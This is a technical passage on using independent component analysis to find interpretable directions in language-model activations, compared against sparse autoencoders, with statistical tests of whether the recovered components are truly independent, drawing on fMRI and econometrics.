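The size of the gap between ICA and SAEs means less, because the comparison favours ICA. Liu and Han projected activations onto ICA's reading directions, the rows of the unmixing matrix, which isolate one component from the others. For SAEs they used the decoder directions, which are the counterpart of the columns of A. If the feature directions w have length one, projecting onto one of them gives

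$$w_j^\top x = s_j + \sum_{k\neq j}(w_j^\top w_k)\,s_k.$$

The sum is interference from every other feature whose direction overlaps with w_j, and this mixing makes the projection's distribution closer to Gaussian. The SAE's feature values are exactly zero at most tokens, so they would have much higher kurtosis than these projections.

### Labelling 150 components

Liu and Han next tested whether people could interpret the components. They drew 50 converged components at random from each model, including some from the embedding layers. An expert annotator looked at the text on which a component scored highest, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences to test it. Because the sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, the annotator labelled the side with the strongest example.

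The tests compared closely matched sentences. One GPT-2 component, labelled "After", scored −22.7 on "after" in a sentence about a puppy running after a ball, but 1.5 on "through" when "through" replaced "after". Another, labelled "Gaming language", responds to the context and not just to the word. It scored 16.4 on "by" in a sentence about healers overwhelmed by damage, but −0.3 on "by" in a sentence with the same structure about an overworked team.

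Of the 150 components, 142 received a label, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert wrote new test sentences for those 127 labels and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. The second expert could see the original labels, so this was a check on them rather than an independent labelling.

The labels ranged from single words and letters to citation formats, Turkish text and immigration policy. Some labels described more complicated patterns, such as a reference to one of two alternatives the text has just introduced.

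Liu and Han list the excess kurtosis of each audited component, and it falls steeply with the annotator's confidence:

| Confidence in the label | Components | Lowest excess kurtosis | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 127 | 1.2 | 24 | 298 |
| Medium | 8 | 7.7 | 14.5 | 40 |
| Low | 7 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 184 |
| Unclear | 8 | −1.1 | 0.5 | 75 |

Eleven of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis below 3, the value for a Laplace variable. Only two of those eleven received a high-confidence label, compared with 125 of the other 139. This is the study's most direct evidence that non-Gaussianity and interpretability are correlated, and weak identification would lead us to expect the same result. However, the annotators could see each component's kurtosis, which may have influenced their confidence.

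Two exceptions show that heavy tails are not enough. A component with an excess kurtosis of 184 seemed to respond to a memorised string in a piece of code, and another, at 75, responded to apostrophes in a pattern the annotator couldn't work out.

Liu and Han did not put random directions or SAE features through the same procedure, so the 142 has no comparison figure. Cunningham and colleagues' automated scores partly fill this gap, since ICA did better than random directions on them.

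A readable, heavy-tailed component can be a mixture. In the earlier example, the sum of two features with shared quiet periods had heavier tails than either feature. If both features concerned legal text, an annotator might confidently label the sum "legal text". The audit therefore supports non-Gaussianity as a sign that a direction is interpretable, but it does not test whether the components are independent or whether they are the features the model uses.

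### How much context a component needs

A component may be easy to label because it responds to a single word. Liu and Han tested for this by cutting away the earlier text. For each of a component's strongest examples, they ran the model on the final token alone, then on the last two tokens, and so on up to eleven. They recorded the smallest number of tokens for which the component kept its sign and ranked among the 15 strongest at the final token. They call the average of these lengths over the examples the component's effective receptive field.

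Components with higher kurtosis needed less context, with a rank correlation between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. The component for "after" had an excess kurtosis of 298 and needed only its own token. The Gemma component for a reference to one of two alternatives had an excess kurtosis of 9.8 and needed 8.6 tokens on average.

The formula for on-off features suggests why. An excess kurtosis of 298 corresponds to a feature active on about 0.3 percent of tokens, which is plausible for a single common word. A topic that covers 5 percent of tokens would have an excess kurtosis of only 15. Kurtosis therefore partly measures rarity, so a researcher who ranks components by it will see word detectors first and broad topics much later.

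Labelling components from lists of examples may make some low-kurtosis components seem less interpretable than they are. An annotator can easily spot a repeated word in such a list, but may miss a pattern that depends on an earlier paragraph.

Most components in the early layers needed only one or two tokens of context. The components that needed the most context were often most common in the middle layers, and the last layers still had many that responded to single tokens.

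In a case study of how components combine at one token, Liu and Han followed the word "bank" through a paragraph that uses it twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. In the embedding layer, all four occurrences have the same components. In later layers of GPT-2 Small, the first river "bank" activates components for water, places and body movement, because the preceding words describe someone sitting on grass. The second river "bank" still activates financial components, because the words that would settle its meaning come after it and the model cannot use them at that point.

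Some components stay active over several words. For example, a financial component in GPT-2's layer 6 rose at "bank" and remained active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". This component tracks the state of the text so far, and an analysis of context residuals would largely remove that signal.

### Finding and removing information about a class

A direction can have a convincing label and still be of little use, so Liu and Han ran two tests from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders.

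The first test, sparse probing, measures how much information a few features hold about a class, such as world news in a set of news articles. The benchmark averages each feature over an article and picks the k features whose averages differ most between world news and other articles. It then trains a linear classifier on those k features alone. Since an ICA component can take positive or negative values, Liu and Han split each one into a positive and a negative feature.

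ICA was competitive with the public SAEs in all three models and consistently better than PCA. As with word embeddings, the comparison with PCA matters most, because when ICA keeps all the dimensions, the two methods differ only in the directions they choose.

The second test, targeted probe perturbation, comes from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and measures how well features separate similar concepts. Given a trained classifier for each class, the test sets the N features most associated with one class to zero and measures how much accuracy each classifier loses. If the features separate the classes well, only the classifier for that class becomes less accurate.

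ICA scored higher than the public SAEs at small and moderate N, but the SAEs caught up at larger N and sometimes overtook it. This is partly because ICA has fewer features. In a full fit of Gemma, 500 features are about 11 percent of the 4,608 that ICA provides after splitting, but only 3 percent of a 16,384-feature SAE, so removing 500 features is a much broader change for ICA.

There is good reason to doubt the second test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the benchmark in three ways and recommends against using targeted probe perturbation at all. (Chanin is also one of the authors of *SAEBench*.)

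- **Repeated runs.** Chanin scored one unchanged SAE five times. With N at 50, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable.
- **Training.** With N at 50 or more, scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, in every SAE tested.
- **Known features.** Chanin built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and trained SAEs on them. With N at 10, the rank correlation between the test score and how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones was −0.03. With N at 500 it was 0.60.

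If less-trained SAEs can score higher than fully trained ones, a higher score for ICA doesn't show that its directions are better. ICA's lead was also at small N, where the scores had almost no relation to the truth. Chanin tested only SAEs, so nobody knows whether the test's flaws raise or lower ICA's score. Liu and Han cite this warning and treat the test as one diagnostic among several.

Sparse probing scores tracked the match to the true directions better, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks about features that the SAEs could be expected to learn. But with 16 features per classifier, almost every SAE detected single features with more than 99 percent accuracy, even though the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Similar probing scores for ICA and SAEs therefore don't imply that both have recovered the features equally well.

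Chanin also cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability scores and sparse probing. Random directions would therefore have been a useful addition to Liu and Han's probing comparison, which includes only PCA and methods that learn dictionaries of features.

Both tests measure effects on classifiers, not on what the model writes. The ICA Lens website's list of open questions, *Future projects*, includes whether editing components can steer a model in practice.

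### Overlap with SAE directions

ICA and SAEs make different assumptions, so agreement between them would be some evidence that both have found something real. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE direction with the largest absolute cosine to it, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. This time they represented each component by its column of the estimated mixing matrix, so that they were comparing the same kind of direction.

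| Model | Lowest cosine among the 50 audited components | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

Chance alone would produce some overlap, because an SAE has thousands of directions. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09. The lowest match is no better than chance. The median cosine of 0.43 is far above it, but still corresponds to an angle of 65 degrees.

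A component and its nearest SAE feature can respond to the same text even when the cosine between them is low. The GPT-2 component "After" had a cosine of only 0.44 with its nearest SAE feature, but that feature was the SAE's most active on the component's top example. In the examples with the lowest cosines, however, the nearest SAE feature was inactive.

The weakest match in the GPT-2 sample was a component the first annotator labelled "Water, Removed" and the second expert shortened to "water token". The component may be a mixture of two unrelated features, since ICA can return at most 768 directions for this model and may have to combine some features. It may also be a genuine feature that the SAE missed. The cosine doesn't show which explanation is right.

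Comparing the two methods sometimes exposed poor labels. A Gemma component labelled "Female-centered narrative" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with an SAE feature whose public label was about positive affirmation and encouragement. The SAE feature activated at 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's enthusiasms and at 77.0 on the same sentence about a man, which suggests that the public label was incomplete.

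On the same sentence, SAE features tended to peak at one or two tokens, while ICA components varied more smoothly across neighbouring words. Part of this difference comes from the SAE's threshold, which hides weak values, so the smoother variation doesn't prove that ICA finds broader features.

SAE directions are not a reliable standard either. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30 percent of their features. ICA might be more consistent. It takes little enough compute to fit many times, but Liu and Han did not compare repeated fits of the same layer. The closest evidence of consistency is still the agreement between languages that Yamagiwa and colleagues found in word embeddings.

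## Testing whether the components are independent

FastICA returns non-Gaussian directions whether or not the data contain independent sources. Those directions may be interpretable and consistent across repeated fits without being independent, so independence needs its own test. Researchers in both brain imaging and economics have encountered this problem.

### A dispute over brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in thousands of small brain volumes called voxels. Researchers often model each scan as a weighted sum of activity maps and use ICA to find the maps. A voxel here corresponds to a token position in a language model. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) pointed out that nothing in the brain's physics makes such maps independent. They argued that FastICA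 and InfoMax, the two most popular ICA algorithms for fMRI, work because the maps are sparse.

The researchers tested this on artificial maps, each a grid of 100 by 100 voxels with one active rectangle. One rectangle covered 15 percent of the grid and the other 20 percent, so the maps were independent when the overlap covered 3 percent. At that overlap, both algorithms failed to unmix the maps. When the researchers moved the rectangles apart, which made the maps dependent, both succeeded. A slower algorithm that also learned the sources' distributions succeeded on the independent maps and failed on the dependent ones. In repeated simulations with the larger rectangles, FastICA worked somewhat better when the maps were independent, but the size of the rectangles affected its results much more. With rectangles of 4 and 5 percent, the first two algorithms worked at every overlap.

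An experiment gave a similar result. Three volunteers watched two flashing wedges, each covering 120 degrees of a disc. The wedges are independent within the disc when they overlap by 40 degrees, because 40/120 equals 120/360, but this overlap helped little if at all. Including more of the brain in the analysis, which made the active regions a smaller share of the data, usually helped more.

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*. They argued that an ICA source is the whole map, including the inactive background, and that the size of the rectangle changes the shape of the source's distribution. The medium and large rectangles gave distributions with two peaks and almost no excess kurtosis, so a kurtosis search can barely detect them, just as it misses an on-off feature active on 21.1 percent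 of tokens.

They then simulated independent sources with the same distributions and added a very large rectangle. Their error measure runs from 0 to 1, and they count values below 0.1 as good.

| Rectangle | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA error | Error of a more flexible ICA algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
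| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The very large rectangle is the least sparse of the four by the 2009 paper's definition, and FastICA did best on it. This is good evidence that the earlier failures came from the shape of the distributions rather than a lack of sparsity.

The two groups also disagreed about a cloud of points lying mostly along two lines. Daubechies and colleagues described its components as Gaussian and attributed ICA's success on it to sparsity. Calhoun and colleagues showed that each source switches between a wide and a narrow Gaussian, which gives it an excess kurtosis above 3.

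Calhoun and colleagues have the better explanation of when FastICA fails. But their new simulations used only independent sources, so they do not refute the successes on dependent maps. The dependence in those maps was mild, however, with a correlation of only about −0.065 between the separated rectangles. Both sides accept that ICA can separate some dependent sources, and Calhoun and colleagues say that specialists already knew this. For language models, this means that Liu and Han's readable components are not evidence of independence.

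### Stable components can be dependent

Agreement between repeated fits is no better evidence of independence. In *Persistence is not Independence*, Doan Nguyen and Bucciol (2026) fitted an ICA-based SVAR to the accounts of 60 firms. For each firm, they checked whether the strongest estimated effect kept appearing in resampled data and whether the recovered shocks passed a test of independence.

| | Shocks passed the independence test | Shocks failed |
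|---|---|---|
| Strongest effect was stable | 9 firms | 11 firms |
| Strongest effect was not stable | 20 firms | 20 firms |

The shocks failed the independence test for 55 percent of the firms with a stable effect and 50 percent of the others, so knowing that a firm's effect was stable was almost no help in predicting whether its shocks were independent.

### Correlating the squares

Zero correlation between components is no evidence either, because whitening imposes it. The simplest informative statistic uses the squares of the components. If s_i and s_j have mean zero and unit variance, then

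$$E(s_i^2 s_j^2) = 1 + \mathrm{Cov}(s_i^2, s_j^2),$$

which equals 1 when they are independent. It is above 1 when the components tend to be large at the same positions, and below 1 when one tends to be small where the other is large.

The two features with shared quiet periods show why an analyst should look for values below 1 as well as above it. After scaling to unit variance, both features' squares equal 10 at the same tenth of positions, so their statistic is 0.1 × 100 = 10. But a kurtosis search returns the features' sum and difference, which are never non-zero together, so the statistic for the returned components is 0.

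The size of the statistic also depends on the tails. The correlation between the squares is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(s_i^2,s_j^2)=\frac{E(s_i^2s_j^2)-1}{\sqrt{(k_i+2)(k_j+2)}},$$

where k_i and k_j are the excess kurtoses. A value of 2 means a correlation of 0.2 between the squares of two Laplace variables, but only about 0.01 for two on-off features that are each active on 1 percent of tokens.

### The economists' bootstrap test

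Montiel Olea and colleagues turn these correlations into a formal test in the appendix to their paper. Their statistic is the root mean square over all pairs of the n estimated shocks:

$$\hat S=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\widehat{\mathrm{Corr}}(\hat s_i^2,\hat s_j^2)^2}.$$

The test uses squares because shared volatility, the dependence economists worry about most, makes squared shocks rise and fall together. The test has four steps.

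1. Estimate the autoregression and the impact matrix, recover the shocks and compute Ŝ.
2. Resample each shock's values separately from the others. This keeps the distribution of each shock but breaks any link between them.
3. Build an artificial dataset from the resampled shocks, estimate the whole model again and compute Ŝ for the new shocks.
4. Repeat many times, and reject independence if the original Ŝ exceeds 95 percent of the artificial ones.

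The new estimation in step 3 matters because ICA chooses the rotation that makes the components look independent. As in the two-source table, raising the components' total kurtosis lowers the sum of E(s_i²s_j²) over pairs. A test that ignored this would treat the fitted components as if they had not been chosen to look independent.

Montiel Olea and colleagues applied the test to US inflation, the output gap and the short-term interest rate, with six lags.

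| Sample | Ŝ | 5% critical value | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–2019 | 0.054 | 0.117 | Not rejected |
| 1973–2019 | 0.168 | 0.120 | Rejected |
| 1985–2019 | 0.166 | 0.132 | Rejected |

The longest sample contains the other two, so its passing the test is weak evidence that the components were independent in the later decades. The conclusion also depended on the choice of test, since a different one, from a 2021 paper by Davis and Ng, did not reject independence in any of the three samples.

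In simulations with 200 quarters of data, the bootstrap test rejected independence more often as shared volatility grew stronger. When the shocks were independent and came from a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, it rejected 11 percent of the time at a nominal 5 percent level, so heavy tails alone cause some false alarms. With independent Laplace shocks, the rejection rate was close to 5 percent.

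### A test for any kind of dependence

Comparing squares can miss dependence completely. Suppose one component is on at half the tokens, so that it is always −1 or 1. The second is ±0.2 when the first is −1 and ±1.4 when it is 1, with either sign equally likely. The second component's size depends entirely on the first, but the first's square is always 1, so E(s_i²s_j²) is exactly 1, as it would be if the two were independent.

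Distance covariance detects this. Take two variables X and Y, with independent copies (X′, Y′) and (X″, Y″) of the pair. In *Independent Component Analysis via Distance Covariance*, Matteson and Tsay (2013) use a definition that for two single variables comes to

$$\mathcal I(X,Y)=E|X-X'||Y-Y'|+E|X-X'|\,E|Y-Y'|-2E|X-X'||Y-Y''|.$$

Distance covariance measures whether observations that are far apart in X also tend to be unusually far apart or close together in Y. It is zero if and only if X and Y are independent. In the example, the three terms combine to give 1.4 + 1.1 − 2.2 = 0.3.

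With more than two components, testing every pair is not quite enough. If two components are independent coin tosses, each −1 or 1, and a third is their product, every pair is independent although any two of them determine the third. *Generalizing Distance Covariance to Measure and Test Multivariate Mutual Dependence* (2017) gives examples where pairwise tests find nothing and a joint test finds the dependence. Matteson and Tsay deal with this by comparing each component with all the later ones together:

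$$\mathcal U = T\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\mathcal I\big(r_k,\,(r_{k+1},\dots,r_n)\big).$$

Here r_k contains the ranks of component k, divided by the number of observations T. The critical value comes from a permutation test. With enough independent observations, the test detects any kind of dependence.

The computation required makes this test difficult to apply to language models. Distance covariance in this form compares every observation with every other, and a million tokens make about 500 billion pairs. An analyst would have to use a few thousand tokens or reserve the test for components that already look dependent.

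### Dependence between components of word embeddings

Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) measured E(s_i²s_j²) for word embeddings in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*. They ran FastICA on 300-dimensional embeddings of 253,854 words, which gives 44,850 pairs of components. FastICA forces the components to be uncorrelated, but many were still clearly dependent.

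| Top words of one component | Top words of the other | E(s_i²s_j²) |
|---|---|---|
| dishes, sauce, fried | beer, beers, ale | 1.93 |
| rabbi, talmud, rabbis | judah, israelites, yahweh | 1.98 |
| blood, organs, liver | disorder, mental, disorders | 2.12 |
| dishes, sauce, fried | statesman, astronomer, philosopher | 0.99 |
| cpu, microprocessor, processor | population, median, estimated | 0.98 |

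These are extreme cases, because Oyama and colleagues drew the related pairs from the 50 that deviated most from 1 and chose the unrelated partners that came closest to 1.

They also ran a more systematic test with GPT-4o mini. For each of the 100 most skewed components, they took the top words of its most dependent partner and those of a random component from the least dependent 30 percent. GPT-4o mini picked the dependent partner as more closely related in 69 percent of comparisons and the random component in 27 percent. With the fifth most dependent partner instead, the figures were 56.5 and 40.5 percent.

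The dependence is spread over many words. A component for DNA and one for acids had a value of 2.32. The largest contributions came from words that belong to both subjects, such as "ribose", but the top six words together account for only about 5 percent of the excess over 1.

Oyama and colleagues also used the dependence to shrink the embeddings, by averaging the components it linked. With ten dimensions left, the similarities between words had a rank correlation of 0.18 with human ratings, compared with 0.12 when the components were grouped at random. So the dependence that remains after ICA carries information about meaning, and the components were not the independent sources that ICA assumes.

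### What is missing for language models

No one appears to have repeated this measurement on the activations of a current language model. Liu and Han report the kurtosis, convergence and labels of their components, but no test of whether the components are dependent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions dependent features as a limit on ICA but gives no measurement.

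The closest figures are for SAE features. *MetaSAEs* (2026) reports φ, a measure of how strongly two features tend to be active together, for about 209 million pairs of features in GPT-2 Large. It was negative for 75.7 percent of pairs and reached about 0.13 for the most strongly linked ones. If φ is the ordinary correlation between two on-off features, each active on 1 percent of tokens, a value of 0.13 means that they are active together about 14 times as often as independent features would be. These figures partly reflect the SAE, whose sparsity limits how many features can be active together, so ICA components could behave differently.

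### Adapting the test to activations

GPT-2 Small's 768 components form 294,528 pairs. Computing the squared statistic for all of them is easy because it takes the same kind of matrix product as a covariance matrix. Interpreting the results is harder because about 14,700 pairs would fail a test at the 5 percent level even if every pair were independent.

Language-model samples are large enough for tests to detect negligible dependence, whereas economists often have too little data to detect dependence that matters. With 200 independent observations, the correlation between the squares of two components has a standard error of about 0.07. With a million, the standard error is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.005 would be highly significant but too small to matter in practice. Some pairs of components will almost certainly fail the test, and the size of their dependence matters more than whether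 they pass.

Rare features make the squared statistic itself unreliable. Under independence its standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{(k_i+3)(k_j+3)-1}{T}}.$$

With a million independent tokens, the estimate has a standard error of 0.1 for two on-off features each active on 1 percent of tokens, and 1 for two each active on 0.1 percent. If the rarer features are independent, they would coincide on about one token in the whole sample, and each such token adds about 1 to the estimate. Two coincidences could therefore produce a value of 2, which looked impressive for word embeddings.

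It is easier to interpret a count of the tokens that two components share among their strongest 1 percent. If the components are independent, they should share 100 tokens in a million on average. Doan Nguyen and Bucciol use a similar measure of joint extremes alongside their main test. Converting values to ranks also limits the influence of outliers, but it compresses a rare feature's entire active range into the top hundredth of the scale, where a rank-based distance covariance gives it little weight.

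Finally, tokens from one document are not independent draws. Liu and Han's million tokens came from about 10,000 documents, roughly 100 from each. If the quantity being averaged has a correlation of 0.05 between tokens of the same document, its standard error is about 2.4 times as large as the formula suggests. Shuffling single tokens would remove this correlation and so hide the larger error. Doan Nguyen and Bucciol permute blocks of neighbouring observations for the same reason, and the natural block for language-model activations is a document.

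Put together, these changes suggest the following procedure:

1. Fit ICA on half of the documents and compute the components on the other half, standardising them again. This replaces the repeated fitting in the economists' bootstrap, which would be slow for a whole layer.
2. Compute E(s_i²s_j²) and the count of shared extreme tokens for every pair.
3. Shuffle the documents separately for each component, so that one component's values from a document about law might stand beside another's from a recipe. Keep the order of tokens within documents, and take the same number from each.
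4. Recompute both statistics, scale each pair's deviation by its usual size across shuffles, and record the largest. After several hundred shuffles, the 95th percentile of these maxima gives a threshold that allows for the number of pairs.
5. Report how many pairs exceed the threshold and by how much, and read the tokens that contribute most. Use distance covariance on a subsample to look for dependence that the squares miss.

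A pair of components can fail the test because the sources are dependent or because ICA estimated the rotation badly. A 3-degree error in the plane of two independent features, each active on 1 percent of tokens, raises the squared statistic from 1 to about 1.5. Refitting on other documents helps distinguish the two causes, since sampling errors should change from fit to fit. Some kinds of real dependence still leave the directions recoverable.

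## Which kinds of dependence leave the directions recoverable

The estimated directions can still be right when the sources fail an independence test. Independence rules out every relation between two sources, but only some of these relations interfere with finding A. For unit-variance sources, the squared statistic used in the tests, E(s_i²s_j²), equals 1 plus a fourth-order cross cumulant, and some theorems prove that A can be identified even when this cumulant is not zero.

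### Mean independence

One source is mean independent of another when knowing the second does not change the expected value of the first:

$$E(s_1 \mid s_2) = E(s_1).$$

The second source may still carry information about the first one's variance or tails. In *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, Mesters and Zwiernik (2022) argue that economic theory often supports this assumption but nothing stronger. For example, supply and demand shocks should not help predict each other, but theory rarely determines whether they become volatile at the same time.

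Mean independence is not symmetric. Ribot and colleagues take s₁ uniform between −1 and 1 and let s₂ be its square. If s₂ is 0.25, s₁ is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, so its expected value is still zero. But s₁ determines s₂, so the expected value of s₂ changes with s₁. Pairwise mean independence requires the condition to hold in both directions for every pair of sources. It is weaker than independence and stronger than zero correlation.

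The two features with shared quiet periods meet this requirement. A separate coin toss sets each one's sign, so its expected value is zero whatever the other does. For features that are simply on or off, mean independence is no weaker than full independence, because the expected value of such a feature is its probability of being on. The weaker assumption helps with features that vary in strength or sign, but it does not cover a feature that is active only when a broader one is.

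### Which cumulants have to be zero

Each assumption sets some entries of the sources' fourth-order cumulant tensor to zero. In the table, different letters stand for different sources, and "free" means the entry can take any value.

| Assumption | iiii | iiij | iijj | iijk | ijkl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | free | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each source mean independent of all the others together | free | 0 | free | 0 | 0 |
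| Pairwise mean independence | free | 0 | free | free | free |
| Zero correlation | free | free | free | free | free |

Mesters and Zwiernik proved that the first two patterns identify A, under conditions on the remaining entries. They conjectured that the third pattern is also enough and proved it for two sources. Ribot and colleagues then proved it for any number of sources.

With two sources, the reason is visible in the kurtosis curve. If m is the iijj entry, the projection at angle t from the first source has excess kurtosis

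$$k(t)=k_1\cos^4t+k_2\sin^4t+6m\cos^2t\,\sin^2t.$$

The slope of this curve is four times the iiij entry for the rotated pair. A rotated pair therefore fits the pattern of pairwise mean independence only if the curve is flat both at t and at t + 90 degrees. The two slopes are

$$\mp(k_1-k_2)\sin 2t-\tfrac12(k_1+k_2-6m)\sin 4t.$$

If both are zero, their difference is also zero, so (k₁ − k₂) sin 2t = 0. When k₁ and k₂ differ, t must be a multiple of 90 degrees whatever the size of m, and the rotation only swaps the sources or flips their signs.

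When k₁ and k₂ are equal, the pair at 45 degrees also fits the pattern. This happens with the features that share quiet periods. Their sum and difference are never both non-zero and have random signs, so they are also mean independent of each other. Mean independence alone therefore cannot identify the real pair.

Ribot and colleagues show that under pairwise mean independence, with any number of sources, the fourth-order tensor determines A exactly when all the sources' fourth cumulants are distinct. The third-order tensor determines A exactly when at most one third cumulant is zero. The third-order condition suits language models better because a layer may have many features that are active on about the same share of tokens. These features would have nearly equal kurtosis, but all of them would be strongly skewed.

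Non-Gaussianity is enough to recover R when the sources are independent, but not when they are only mean independent. For example, sources with a spherical joint distribution (one that rotations leave unchanged) are mean independent and can have heavy tails, but the data contain no information about R.

### Dropping one condition

Pairwise mean independence sets n(n−1) fourth-order entries to zero, twice the number of unknown angles. Despite this surplus, Ribot and colleagues prove that an analyst generally cannot give up even one of these zeros. If s₂ is no longer mean independent of s₁, but every other condition holds, no single cumulant tensor identifies A.

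With two sources, a single remaining condition requires only that the curve of kurtosis against direction be flat at one of the two axes. The curve is flat at its highest and lowest points, which are usually not at right angles, so at least one wrong rotation usually satisfies the condition too. The data therefore narrow the rotation to a few candidates but do not determine which is correct.

The theorem describes typical distributions, but there are exceptions, such as a standard Gaussian source s₁ paired with s₂ = (s₁² − 1)/√2. Here s₁ determines s₂, so mean independence fails in one direction. But both iiij entries of the fourth-order tensor happen to be zero, and the fourth cumulants are 0 and 12, so the tensor identifies A.

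### An algorithm for mean-independent sources

Ribot and colleagues turn the zero pattern into an estimator:

1. Whiten the data to get z.
2. Estimate the fourth-order cumulant tensor of z.
3. Search for the rotation Q that minimises

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\left[\kappa_4(Q^\top z)_{ijjj}\right]^2,$$

using gradient steps that stay within the set of orthogonal matrices.

4. Take Qᵀz as the sources.

One test used a million observations of two sources, each a weighted sum of a component from an independent pair and one from a dependent pair. The dependent pair's values lay inside a diamond, so one had to be small when the other was large. The new method recovered the mixing matrix at every weight, while FastICA and two other ICA methods recovered it only when the dependent pair's weight was below about 0.6. Under mean independence, the true axes are still a stationary point of the ICA methods' objective,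 but strong dependence can create a better optimum elsewhere.

They also analysed 91,648 recordings of brain activity from 64 scalp electrodes, reduced to five dimensions. The table gives the size of the cumulants that should have been zero, as a share of the whole tensor.

| Method | Violation of mean independence | Violation of independence |
|---|---|---|
| Whitened data, no rotation | 0.50 | 0.97 |
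| FastICA | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| JADE, an ICA method based on fourth cumulants | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Search for independence | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Search for mean independence | 0.09 | 0.56 |

Each search result is the best of 50 starts, chosen separately for each column. No rotation comes close to independence, but some come fairly close to mean independence. Part of this difference arises simply because mean independence imposes fewer constraints. A fourth-order tensor for five sources has 70 distinct entries. Independence sets 65 of them to zero, while mean independence sets only 20.

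The search does not scale to a layer of activations. The number of random starts it needed grew roughly as 10^(n−2), where n is the number of dimensions. At that rate, even twenty components, the size suggested earlier for a Bayesian model, would take about 10^18 starts.

### A scale shared by all the sources

The objection that Montiel Olea and colleagues raise against ICA in economics concerns a dependence that mean independence allows. Their two shocks share a volatility τ:

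$$s_{1t}=\tau_t\,\zeta_{1t},\qquad s_{2t}=\tau_t\,\zeta_{2t},$$

where ζ₁ and ζ₂ have mean zero and are independent of each other and of τ. In a crisis τ is large and both shocks tend to be large, but neither predicts the other's sign.

For a numerical example, suppose that τ² is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance and that ζ₁ and ζ₂ have unit variance. Then τ² has mean 1 and τ⁴ has mean 1.25. The average fourth power of every projection is therefore 1.25 times what it would be without the shared volatility. If k_ζ is the excess kurtosis of a projection of ζ₁ and ζ₂, the same projection of the shocks has

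$$k_s = 1.25\,(k_\zeta+3)-3 = 1.25\,k_\zeta+0.75.$$

The shared scale stretches the kurtosis curve and lifts it, but leaves its peaks and troughs where they were.

| Distribution of ζ₁ and ζ₂ | Mean of τ⁴ | Excess kurtosis along the true axes | At 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Laplace | 1.25 | 4.5 | 2.625 |
| Coin tosses (−1 or 1) | 1.25 | −1.75 | −0.5 |
| Coin tosses (−1 or 1) | 10 | 7 | 17 |

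In the Gaussian case, the curve is flat and nothing is identified. Montiel Olea and colleagues point out that the estimate is then an essentially arbitrary rotation of the true effects. Both shocks still have heavy tails and would fail a normality test, so an economist who checks only for non-Gaussianity might miss the problem.

In the Laplace case, the shocks are just as clearly dependent, but maximising kurtosis still finds the true axes. In general, each shock has excess kurtosis vk_ζ + 3(v − 1), where k_ζ is the excess kurtosis of ζ₁ and ζ₂, and v is the mean of τ⁴ when τ² has mean 1. If ζ₁ and ζ₂ are themselves heavy-tailed, the peaks stay on the true axes however strong the shared volatility is. Mesters and Zwiernik's condition for a single shared scale requires ζ₁ and ζ₂ to have different fourth moments, so two Laplace variables fail it. The zero pattern allows both the true axes and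 the 45-degree ones, and an analyst needs to know that ζ₁ and ζ₂ have heavy tails to choose the pair with higher kurtosis.

In the coin-toss example, a search for the largest absolute kurtosis still finds the true axes when the shared volatility is mild. Once v exceeds 2, the search returns the sum and the difference of the tosses instead. The last row is the example of shared quiet periods, where τ² is 10 at a tenth of positions and zero elsewhere.

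Simulations by Mesters and Zwiernik fit this pattern. The simulations used two sources, 200 observations and a strongly varying shared scale, for which v is 6. The error measure is 0 for a perfect estimate and 1 for a 45-degree error, and a random rotation scores about 0.44 on average.

| Distribution of ζ₁ and ζ₂ | FastICA | Mesters and Zwiernik's fourth-order estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.44 | 0.30 |
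| One sharp peak, heavy tails | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Two well-separated peaks | 0.66 | 0.12 |

FastICA did no better than chance with Gaussian ζ₁ and ζ₂, and worse than chance with two-peaked ones, which, like the coin tosses, have negative excess kurtosis. In the other column, the Gaussian score beats chance even though the data contain no information about the rotation, so only scores well below 0.30 there are good evidence of recovery.

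The kurtosis formula also describes unlimited data, and finite samples can give worse results. Mesters and Zwiernik found that FastICA did not become more accurate as the sample grew when ζ₁ and ζ₂ had heavy-tailed t-distributions. When the scale varies strongly, a few observations dominate the fourth moments, which can hide a kurtosis peak that is in the right place.

### Independent by definition

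In the shared-volatility model, the economists' defence that basic impulses are independent by definition holds for ζ₁, ζ₂ and whatever moves τ.

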